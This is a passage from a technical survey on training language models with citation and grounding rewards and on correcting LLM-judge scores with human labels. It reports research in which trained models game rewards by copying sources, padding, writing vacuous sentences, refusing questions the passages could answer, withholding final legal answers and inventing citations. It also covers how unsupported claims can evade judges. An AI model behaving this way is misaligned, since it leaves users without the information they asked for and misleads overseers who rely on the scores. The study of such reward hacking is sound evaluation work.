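Suppose a model produces 200 sentences, and 95% of those it copies and 80% of those it writes itself have support. If it copies 80 sentences, 76 of those and 96 of the other 120 have support, so the reward R is 172/200, or 0.86. If it copies 140, 133 of those and 48 of the other 60 have support, so R is 181/200, or 0.905. R rises by 4.5 points, although the support rate for the sentences the model writes itself is still 80%.

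Copied sentences are supported more often. In the RAGTruth dataset, human annotators marked errors in 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of those the model wrote itself, so the judges' preference for shared wording does not fully explain the gap. Among answers to the same question, those that copied more earned a higher reward for every model and dataset that Pham and colleagues sampled.

### What models learned from the reward

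The main training method was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to a question, and each answer receives an advantage:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the eight answers) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. Pham and colleagues also tried DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher reward.

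The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. All columns except length are percentages. Exact match is the share of the expected short answers that appear in the response.

| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words per answer | Copied words | Refusals | Vacuous sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
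| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |
| DPO, pairs with equal copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9 | 6.1 | 21.5 |

Plain GRPO nearly reached the maximum reward, but its answers shrank from 74 to 14 words and contained far fewer of the facts the questions called for. In 81% of the answers, the model had written no sentence of its own. With Llama-3.1-8B, the most frequent sentences instead became "A film was made." and "A song was released.", and the model received a reward of 99.8 with an exact match of 0.5. It copied very little, so a developer who monitored only copying would have missed the problem.

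**The KL penalty.** This standard safeguard lowers the reward as the model's output probabilities drift away from those of the original model. It kept copying at the original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. Pham and colleagues argue that no setting of the penalty would have prevented this, because the ideal model under the penalty still favours whatever earns more reward:

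new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

β is the strength of the penalty, 0.04 in the experiment. If a copied answer earns 1 and a more informative one earns 0.8, the odds in favour of the copied answer grow by a factor of exp(0.2/0.04), or about 148. With β at 0.4 the factor is only about 1.6, but the stronger penalty holds back real improvements just as much.

**The copy penalty.** This version kept the KL penalty and also penalized copied words, by an amount set to cancel the usual advantage of copying. Copying fell to 11.8%, and the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. The reward stayed at 92, so the checker must have accepted most of these refusals. Many were unjustified. Across all models and datasets, when models trained this way refused, the passages at least partly answered the question 47.2% of the time.

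DPO increased copying even when the two answers in every pair had copied almost the same amount from the passages. Better-supported sentences tend to stay close to the passages' wording, so training a model to prefer them also brings its wording closer to the passages', even without a direct reward for copying.

### Crediting only what the model writes

GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, based on the reward for the whole answer. Suppose one answer has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and another has two supported sentences in the model's own words and one unsupported. The rewards are 1 and 2/3, so training strengthens the copied sentence more than the two supported sentences in the second answer. Deleting the unsupported sentence would raise the second reward to 1, which teaches the model to write less. In a sample of answers from untrained models, GRPO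 would have strengthened 72.0% of the copied sentences it affected, 58.8% of the vacuous ones, and 75.5% of the supported sentences that were neither.

Pham and colleagues propose Authored-Sentence Credit, which gives each sentence its own credit:

credit = 0 if the sentence is copied, vacuous or unsupported; otherwise 1 − ln(q) / ln(0.5)

Here q is the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence. A probability of 0.6 earns a credit of 0.26, and 0.9 earns 0.85. The method compares each credit with the average over all sentences in all eight answers:

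advantage of a sentence = (its credit − average credit of all sentences) / standard deviation of all credits

A copied, vacuous or unsupported sentence always has the lowest advantage in its group, so training never strengthens it. In the paper's example, an answer has one copied sentence, one vacuous sentence and one supported sentence that is neither. GRPO gives all three an advantage of +0.5, while the new method gives the third +1.0 and the other two −1.0.

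The researchers trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five datasets, three of which were not used in training. In the median case, the share of unsupported sentences among those a model wrote itself fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones per answer rose by 46%. Copying, vacuous sentences and refusals fell in every case.

Two language models also compared the answers with those of the untrained models. The table gives averages over all models and datasets, except that key points are available for only three datasets. A tie counts as half a win. "Sentence reward" means GRPO with separate support scores for each sentence but without the tests for copied and vacuous sentences.

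| Training | Reward | Wins against untrained model, Gemma | Wins against untrained model, Mistral | Key points of reference answer covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | – | – | 45.0% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.7% | 43.6% | 43.4% | 42.0% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 90.2% | 34.8% | 30.8% | 31.4% |
| Sentence reward | 92.2% | 49.5% | 48.0% | 45.1% |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 90.6% | 51.0% | 49.1% | 46.8% |

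The method with the highest reward made the models' answers worse than they were without training. Authored-Sentence Credit avoided this, but the judges rated its answers no better overall than the untrained models'. Two human annotators preferred its answers in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained models' in 12, a difference that could be due to chance.

The evidence for fewer unsupported sentences is stronger. In Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 250 questions, the annotators found that 33.2% of the model's own sentences lacked support before the training and 24.8% after it. The corresponding rates for all models come from Gemma-4-31B as judge and are probably too low in absolute terms, because a sentence counted as an error only if the judge rated it almost certain to lack support.

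Whether the method beats its rivals depends partly on which results are counted. On three of the four models, the sentence reward produced a lower average error rate than the method did. Pham and colleagues exclude most such results because the rival method relied on a shortcut, such as raising the share of copied words by more than 3 percentage points. Under this rule, their method has the lowest error rate in 18 of 20 cases. If the limit is raised to 10 points, their method has the lowest rate in only 8. Whichever limit is used, their method produced far more supported sentences in the models' own words than the sentence reward did.

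### What the new credit could miss

The test for copying compares words, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own writing. Pham and colleagues checked whether models had learned to stay just below the test's limit, but the share of the models' own sentences just below it fell from 11.3% before training to 9.2% after. Longer training could still lead models to exploit this loophole.

None of the three tests detects repetition, so a model could state the same supported fact three times in different words and receive credit each time. The results don't show that this happened, but the number of supported sentences rose far more than the coverage of key points, which increased only from 45.0% to 46.8%. Part of the difference is harmless, because the models rewrote material they had previously copied.

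The method also discourages refusals, including correct ones. When the passages lacked an answer, the models mostly refused before training but mostly answered after it, and Gemma usually rated the original refusal as better. A better score also doesn't show that a model relies more on the passages, since a fact recalled from training earns full credit if the passages support it.

Someone who asks for the maximum dose of a drug or the wording of a contract clause may want the source's exact text, because a small change in wording can change the meaning. Quotations are also easier to check. Pham and colleagues accept that the ordinary reward suits applications where quotation is preferred, and they mention another method that trains models to copy more so that they invent less. Their judge chose a copied sentence over a paraphrase with the same content 47.2% of the time, which is almost no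 preference.

The GRPO answers were therefore flawed mainly because they left things out. A system that quotes its sources would still need a separate score for completeness, or it could learn to quote one safe sentence and stop. It would also need a check that the quotation answers the question, to catch cases like Bing Chat's copied statements about biological evolution. For systems meant to explain, reporting separate support rates for copied and written sentences is useful.

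### A citation reward taken apart

Rewards for citations can contain similar loopholes. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an agent that searches the web and scientific papers and writes long reports with citations. The main reward came from question-specific criteria, and a smaller one scored the citations:

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 of the claims + 0.4 × share of cited passages that exist

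Each claim's F1 is the harmonic mean of its recall and precision, as in citation F1.

Each term could give credit for something other than good grounding:

- **Existence.** This term checks that each citation points to a passage the search step really returned. It stops the model from inventing sources, but a real passage on the wrong topic counts in full.
- **Recall.** A language model decides whether the cited passages support the claim fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). An uncited claim gets 1 if the judge thinks it needs no citation, so vague or obvious statements earn full marks.
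- **Precision.** The judge decides whether the cited passages, joined together, are relevant to the claim. It gives one verdict for all of them, so a claim could cite one good passage and several useless ones without losing anything. ALCE's citation precision would penalise the useless ones. An uncited claim automatically gets 1.

The next table applies the formula to the museum answer and some invented variations.

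| Answer | Average F1 | Share of cited passages that exist | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original museum answer | 0.60 | 1 | 0.76 |
| The same, plus five statements that need no citation | 0.80 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Every claim has partial support from a relevant passage | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Every claim cites a real passage that doesn't support it | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| No citations, and no statement that needs one | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
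| One supported claim with its citation, and otherwise only statements that need none | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

An answer in which every claim is only partly supported scores higher than the museum answer, in which three of five claims are fully supported. The last answer gets the maximum score, no matter how little it tells the reader. Two other rewards are even easier to satisfy. One gives partial credit for including at least one citation anywhere, and the other gives full credit for any three searches.

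The formulas allow these exploits, but the experiments don't show that the agent used them, and the main reward works against some of them. During training, a language model compares the agent's answers and writes new criteria, including negative ones for bad habits. Shao and colleagues say such criteria can suppress habits like copying passages word for word to raise citation precision. In a demonstration with a single question, negative criteria made answers with irrelevant Python code less common, but the demonstration didn't test copying.

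Shao and colleagues continued one training run with and without the citation reward and got comparable results, so the gains came mainly from the question-specific criteria. The versions of the agent with the highest training reward did not always score best on outside benchmarks. The researchers suggest that one cause could be a model adapting to the preferences of the judge used in training. A developer can check for this by scoring the finished system with a judge not used in training, as Pham and colleagues did.

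### Counting citations in legal answers

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, removed every check on quality and rewarded a model for looking like a lawyer. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. The reward combined three counts, each measured relative to the original model's usual level and limited at both ends:

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × words

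| Measure on 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a final "yes" or "no" in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, among responses with such an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy fell sharply, almost entirely because the model stopped giving a final answer. The apparent improvement among the remaining answers is based on about 35 responses, and the same measure fell from 54.2% to 20.0% on a smaller test set.

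Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and prove that never answering is optimal under their reward. The proof assumes that a response can contain just as many citations, legal terms and words whether or not it ends with an answer. Under that assumption, a long response that ends with "Answer: Yes" earns exactly the same reward, so the proof shows only that the model gains nothing by answering. Not answering earns more only if responses with answers tend to be shorter.

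The collapse may also have happened simply because many responses were cut off before they reached the answer. The experiment limited responses to 256 tokens, and the prompt told the model to put its answer last. The reward for length continued beyond that limit, so responses grew until they reached it. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish truncation from a learned preference for not answering. Rerunning the trained model with a higher limit would settle the question. The study also used only one training run.

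The reward was flawed under either explanation, and the paper proposes several repairs. The model could answer first, and the reward for length could stop below the limit. A bonus for correct answers would also help, but it would have to exceed roughly 2 for a short correct answer to score as well as a long one, since a bare "Answer: Yes" earned about −1.1 and responses late in training averaged about 1.0.

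The fourth repair is to count only citations that appear in a database of cases. In a smaller set of responses, all 12 case names the trained model produced passed an automated check that covered only their form. One name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times, which suggests a memorised pattern. Others may have been shortened versions of real names. Nobody looked them up, so the rate of invented cases is unknown.

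### Are invented citations a result of training?

The legal experiment used a deliberately bad reward. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked whether ordinary training has a similar effect. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. If the people or programs that rate answers favor those with sources but rarely check the sources, training on their ratings could teach a model to invent sources.

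The study compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with later versions of the same models that developers had trained to follow instructions and produce preferred answers. The models answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine without being able to search. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure sources, and a third were about invented subjects and had no source. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and the analysis before querying any model.

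The clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. For the first twelve models, the table gives the estimated share of responses with at least one invented citation.

| Models | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for at least two citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Further trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. The difference was 33.5 points before correcting for a problem Naboulsi had found, which was that the automatic checks sometimes accepted invented citations as real. After adding three more models to the comparison, the difference was 41.5 points. The drop among base models was less robust, because one of the new models, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, invented many more citations when asked for them.

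Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also used a prompt that asked for a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning sources. Among the further-trained models, the share of responses with invented citations was 28.4 percentage points higher with the prompt asking for citations than with this control. Length therefore doesn't explain the effect, but more citations also give a response more chances to include an invented one. If each citation had an independent 40% chance of being invented, a response with one citation would include an invented one 40% of the time, and a response with two would 64% of the time. Adjusting for the number of citations made the effect much smaller but did not eliminate it.

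Base models also had fewer opportunities to invent sources. The base version of OLMo-2 gave a citation in 5.3% of its responses, compared with 76.3% for the final version. A low rate of invented citations can therefore mean that a model rarely gave citations when asked for them.

**The main prediction failed.** Naboulsi expected training to increase invention most steeply on questions with obscure sources, where the incentive to invent a plausible reference is especially strong. Invention rose on these questions from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final versions, but it rose about as steeply on questions with well-known sources. The estimated ratio of the increase in odds for obscure sources to that for well-known sources was 1.09 per training stage (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21). With fifteen models, the ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.86 to 1.01), which points slightly away from the prediction.

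The timing also fits poorly with an explanation based on rewards. Most of the increase had already occurred after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers and receives no reward. The later stages, which train on preferences or rewards, added less. A model could learn from the examples that good answers contain references without learning how to find real ones.

Another experiment tested what an evaluator would reward if it did not check whether cited sources existed. A simple program learned to distinguish base models' answers from later models' answers by surface features of their citations. On a family of models it had not been trained on, it preferred the final version's answer in 85.8% of pairs, mainly because that answer contained more citations. The program learned this preference from the difference between the two kinds of model, so the result shows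 that counting citations would favour invented ones, but not that any developer's reward does so.

Naboulsi also looked for signs of invented citations in the internal values of an 8-billion-parameter model. A classifier trained on true and false statements did no better than chance at identifying them, with an AUROC of 0.43. One trained on citations from other questions reached 0.89. This result doesn't show that the model "knows" when a source is fake, and the planned test on a 70-billion-parameter model did not take place.

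Naboulsi asks whether invented citations are reward hacking and concludes "possibly, but not proven", because the models may have been following an instruction to supply references. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to train the same model twice, rewarding every citation in the first run and only citations that exist in the second. Sahoo and Shenk did only the first run, so they had nothing to compare it with.

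## Correcting a score for the judge's errors

An automatic judge's score is usually too high or too low, but a sample of human labels can show by how much. People and the judge label the same claims, and comparing their labels gives the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR).

Let t be the true share of claims with support and q the share that the judge accepts. The judge correctly accepts some supported claims and wrongly accepts some unsupported ones:

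q = t × TPR + (1 − t) × (1 − TNR)

Collecting the terms with t gives q = t × (TPR + TNR − 1) + (1 − TNR), so:

t = (q + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) proposed it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

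The table applies it to two of the judges that Goo and colleagues tested on SciFact, assuming 90% of a system's claims have support.

| Judge | TPR | TNR | Share the judge accepts | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore | 0.90 | 0.54 | 85.6% | 0.396 / 0.44 = 90% |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 42.2% | 0.342 / 0.38 = 90% |

The raw scores differ by 43 points, and the formula recovers the true share from both. Each judge's raw score is correct at only one value of t, where its two kinds of error cancel. This value is 82% for AttrScore and 13% for GPT-4o. The raw score is too high when t is below this value and too low when t is above it.

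The correction also magnifies uncertainty. Dividing by 0.44 turns an error of one point in q into an error of 2.3 points in t. TPR and TNR are also estimates, based on SciFact's 208 labelled pairs, of which only 71 lack support. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the 95% margin around the corrected 90% would be about 11 points either way for AttrScore and 20 for GPT-4o, even if the judges had checked an unlimited number of claims. Intervals that ignore the judge's errors are narrower, but in a simulation by Lee and colleagues they almost never contained the true share, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

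### When the error rates do not carry over

The formula works only if the judge makes errors on the new claims at the same rates as on the labelled ones. The rates from SciFact did not hold for the citations from research systems that Goo and colleagues checked. A judge with a TPR of 0.46 would flag at least 54% of citations, but none of their five judges flagged more than about 18%.

In their sample of 300 of these citations, GPT-4o accepted 93.3%. Applying the formula with GPT-4o's error rates from SciFact gives an estimated 224% of citations supported. AttrScore accepted 95.7%, which gives 113%. The estimates may exceed 100% because models writing from a passage keep more of its wording than SciFact's claims do, which would make the judges more likely to accept their sentences.

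Impossible results like these are useful warnings, but many implementations of the formula cap results at 100%, and here they would report that every citation has support. A simple check is to compare q with the range the formula allows, from 1 − TNR to TPR, which is 8% to 46% for GPT-4o. A value far outside this range means that the error rates don't apply, but they may also not apply when the value is inside it.

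### Tests on other systems

Godbole and Jia tested three corrections on RAGTruth, where people had labelled the output of six language models. They used the labels for each model in turn to correct the judge, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, then estimated the share of unsupported claims for each of the other five. One correction applied the error-rate formula to the share of unsupported claims. The other two moved the judge's cut-off from 0.5, either to make its error estimate match the human one or to maximise balanced accuracy.

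The table gives the average distance from the human figure, in percentage points.

| Type of text | No correction | Error-rate formula | Cut-off matched to human error rate | Cut-off with best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
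| Texts written from Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The formula made the estimates worse on three of the four types of text. Much of the added error came from labelling claims from a model that made few mistakes. Only 0.8% of GPT-3.5-turbo's claims in the CNN/Daily Mail summaries lacked support, too few to measure how well the judge detects such claims. When the formula used the labels for those claims, its estimates for the other five models were off by an average of 65.6 points. When it used labels for claims from Llama-2-13b-chat, of which 9.6% lacked support, the average error was 1.8 points. Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the system with the lowest error rate.

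Matching the cut-off to the human error rate helped on all four types of text. It makes wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out for the labelled model, so it can fail for a model with a very different share of supported claims. On the Yelp texts, the estimate for the worst-affected model was still off by an average of 13.1 points, which illustrates some of this risk. The method also needs a judge that gives scores instead of plain verdicts.

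Tuning for balanced accuracy made the estimates worse everywhere. Balanced accuracy gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, however rare the unsupported ones are. If 95% of claims are supported, a judge with a TPR and TNR of 80% marks only 77% of them as supported.

**Comparing two systems.** A judge can also be better at checking one system's answers than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied judges of whether exam answers were correct. That task differs from judging support, but the same statistics apply. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge Mistral Large scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened this gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

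The cause was visible in advance in the formula's denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, which was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The judge could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler recommends reporting this denominator for each system and how much it differs between systems, with an interval for the difference. But on mathematics questions, where that difference could have been zero, the shared correction still produced a clear gap of 8.9 points between two models that were practically tied.

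### Labelling the system's own claims

The safest labels come from a random sample of the claims being scored. Prediction-powered inference starts from the human result on that sample and uses the judge to adjust it:

estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (judge's share over all claims − judge's share in the sample)

Suppose a judge accepts 70% of a system's 2,000 claims. People label a random sample of 200 and find that 88% are supported, while the judge accepts 66% of the same 200. The judge's lower figure here suggests that the sample has a slightly higher share of unsupported claims than the whole set. With λ at 1, the estimate rises to 92%. With λ at 0.5 it is 90%, and with λ at 0 it stays at the human figure of 88%.

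A refinement called PPI++ chooses λ from the data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that λ is close to 0 when the judge adds no information and close to 1 when the judge is accurate. With enough human labels, the result is therefore at least as precise as an estimate from the human sample alone. With very few labels it can be less precise, and the software described in that paper requires at least 15.

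In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma 14.9 points ahead. Gemma was ahead, but the estimate was about three times the true gap, and its interval (5.9 to 23.7) excluded the true value. On mathematics, the same method's estimates were close to zero.

Prediction-powered inference fails if the labels come from a different system with a different share of supported claims. Suppose half of an old system's claims have support and 90% of a new one's do. AttrScore, with its SciFact error rates, would accept 68% of the old claims and 85.6% of the new ones. With λ at 1, prediction-powered inference would add this 17.6-point rise to the old system's 50% and estimate 67.6% for the new one. The error-rate formula would give the correct 90%, because Lee and colleagues' method requires only that the judge's error rates stay the same. Fresh labels from the new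 system remove the need for either assumption.

Human labels can give a more precise estimate on their own than when they are used to correct a judge's score. If 208 human labels came from a random sample of the system's claims, and 90% of those claims had support, the margin of error without a judge would be about 4 points, compared with 11 points for AttrScore with the formula. Lee and colleagues worked out when the formula beats using the same labels directly. For a judge whose TPR and TNR are equal, both must be at least 85% when half the claims have support, and at least about 93% when 90% have support.

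The best judges on LLM-AggreFact have an average balanced accuracy below 80%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark. The formula could still save work if one set of labels were used for many systems, but this use failed in tests by Godbole and Jia and by Fiedler.

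*The RAT* (2026) added GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on answers and retrieved documents to 200 human-labelled examples. The judge wrongly accepted so many failures that even large numbers of its verdicts could not replace a modest number of human ones.

### Claims from the same answer

The margins above assume that claims are independent, but claims in one answer usually share passages and mistakes. If the search step returns the wrong document, every claim in the answer may lack support. A thousand claims from 100 answers therefore give a less precise score than a thousand claims each from a different answer.

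Suppose those thousand claims come from 100 answers with ten claims each, and 80% of the claims have support. If the claims are independent, the margin of error is 2.5 points either way. If the claims in each answer always succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 100 observations, and the margin is 7.8 points. Most cases lie in between. For example, a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same answer gives a margin of 4.1 points.

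The usual remedy is to resample questions instead of claims:

1. Draw 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the claims for each question drawn, and calculate the score.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Ding and colleagues used clustered intervals of this kind to compare judges. For a corrected score, each repetition should also redraw the labelled sample and recalculate TPR and TNR or λ, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in the correction. For a comparison of two systems, each repetition should use the same questions for both, since a hard question tends to lower both scores. Fiedler follows both rules but does not account for dependence between claims.

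The same applies to labelling. Two hundred labels from 200 answers are more informative than 200 labels from 20 long reports, although the second set takes less time because the labellers have fewer sources to read.

### Flagging a guaranteed share of bad citations

A reader can't tell from an accurate overall rate which citations to distrust. Goo and colleagues therefore use split conformal prediction to set a cut-off that catches a chosen share of the unsupported citations. The method needs a judge that gives scores and a set of citations that people have found unsupported.

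The method sorts the judge's scores for these citations from lowest to highest. If a is the share of unsupported citations that the user is willing to miss, the cut-off is the k-th score, where:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − a), rounded up

The system then flags every citation that scores at or below the cut-off. With 99 known unsupported citations and a = 0.1, k is 90.

A new unsupported citation's score can fall in any of 100 places among the 99 known scores, from below them all to above them all. If the citation comes from the same source as the others, every place is equally likely. In 90 of the 100 places, its score is at or below the 90th-lowest known score, so the system flags it with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed or how good the judge is.

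The rounding and the "+ 1" matter when labels are scarce. In tests by Goo and colleagues with 25 known unsupported citations and a target of 90%, the rule caught 92%, while a cut-off at the ordinary 90th percentile caught 85%. With fewer than nine such citations, k is larger than n, and only flagging everything would guarantee 90%. The guarantee holds on average over possible labelled samples, so the cut-off from any one sample may catch less than the target.

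**False flags.** The guarantee covers only unsupported citations, so it doesn't limit how many supported ones are flagged. A judge that gave random scores would still catch 90% of unsupported citations by flagging about 90% of all citations. With AttrScore and a target of 90%, Goo and colleagues' system flagged 2.5% of citations written without a research pipeline, 3.3% of OpenScholar's and 6.1% of PaperQA2's, which is few enough for a person to review.

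**Failure on harder citations.** These low figures depend on the unsupported citations used to set the cut-off. Those citations came from QASA, a set of questions about research papers, and paired each answer with an irrelevant passage from the same paper. They were easy to detect with AttrScore, which gave them an average score of 0.20. SciFact's unsupported claims are harder to detect because each cites a passage that is on the right topic but contradicts the claim. Their average score was 0.50.

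The guarantee assumes that the new unsupported citations are no different as a group from the labelled ones, an assumption called exchangeability. Here they were different, and the cut-off that caught 90% of the QASA citations caught only 37% of the SciFact ones. Cut-offs meant to catch 94% and 98% caught 44% and 61% of the SciFact citations. Goo and colleagues consider the SciFact claims close to the hardest case, so the catch rate in real use is probably between the SciFact and QASA rates.

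Setting the cut-off on the SciFact claims restored the 90% catch rate, but the system then flagged about 46% of the citations from the research systems. If a tenth of those citations lacked support, at least 36 of every 46 flags would be false alarms.

Goo and colleagues recommend setting the cut-off using labels from the system in use, and suggest labelling at least 200 flagged citations. Taken literally, this would not work, because the citations flagged by an old cut-off all score at or below it. The sample would leave out unsupported citations that scored above it. The labels should come from a random sample of all citations. The method uses only the unsupported ones, so if 5% lack support, finding 200 takes about 4,000 labels.

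### Labels made by models

Replacing the human labellers with a stronger model would make all these methods cheaper, but they would then correct the judge's score towards that model's labels instead of human ones. Suppose half of a system's claims have support, and the labelling model accepts 95% of the supported claims and 30% of the others. It labels 62.5% of the claims as supported, so prediction-powered inference will converge on 62.5% instead of the true 50%. Adding more of the model's labels narrows the interval around 62.5% but doesn't correct the error.

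Agreement between models can't rule this out. On answers from search engines, the two frontier models that Ding and colleagues compared agreed with a kappa of 0.90, but the models' labels diverged from the human ones. If the judge and the labelling model make the same mistakes, the judge's measured TPR and TNR will be too high, and the correction will be too small.

*FACTUM* (2026) uses model labels more carefully. It had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct label citations that its own models had produced, and two people then checked 100 of the labels. The average kappa was 0.68 between the model and the people, and 0.71 between the two people. This is good evidence that the labels are about as reliable as one person's on that task, but 100 checks are too few to measure the model's TPR and TNR precisely. The labels also varied by less than 1.5% across sampling settings, but this doesn't show that they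 are correct, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time.

When people can label only a few hundred claims, a better plan is to have the stronger model judge the claims and use the human labels to correct the score for its errors.

### After training against the judge

A model trained with the judge's score as its reward learns to avoid the unsupported claims that the judge catches but may keep making the ones the judge misses, so the judge's true negative rate (TNR) on the model's answers falls. Goo and colleagues leave this case to future work, but the effect on each correction can be predicted from its assumptions.

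Suppose 80% of a model's claims have support both before and after training, and AttrScore's TNR falls from 0.54 to 0.30 while its TPR stays at 0.90. AttrScore's acceptance rate then rises from 81.2% to 86%, although the share of supported claims hasn't changed. Correcting with the old error rates gives a rise from 80% to 91%, more than twice the uncorrected rise. A cut-off tuned on the old answers has the same weakness. The conformal guarantee also no longer holds, because the new unsupported citations score higher than the ones used to set the cut-off.

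Corrections remain valid only if they use new human labels from a random sample of the trained model's answers. PPI++ is the most robust of these corrections because, if training has made the judge useless, λ falls towards 0 and the estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone. The error-rate formula remains correct, but its interval becomes very wide as TPR + TNR − 1 approaches 0. A new conformal cut-off again catches the guaranteed share, but may flag almost everything to do so. Developers also have to keep the new labels out of training and out of the choice between versions of the model, or the model may adapt to those labels too.

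Rechecking the judge on old examples would not reveal the problem, because an unchanged judge gives the same verdicts on those examples after a system has been trained against it. Only its error rates on the new answers have changed. A fixed set of labelled answers can reveal a change in the judge itself. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses this related case, in which the judge changes over time, and uses human labels to separate changes in the judge from changes in the system.

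New labels cannot fix padding or copying either, because people accept such sentences too.
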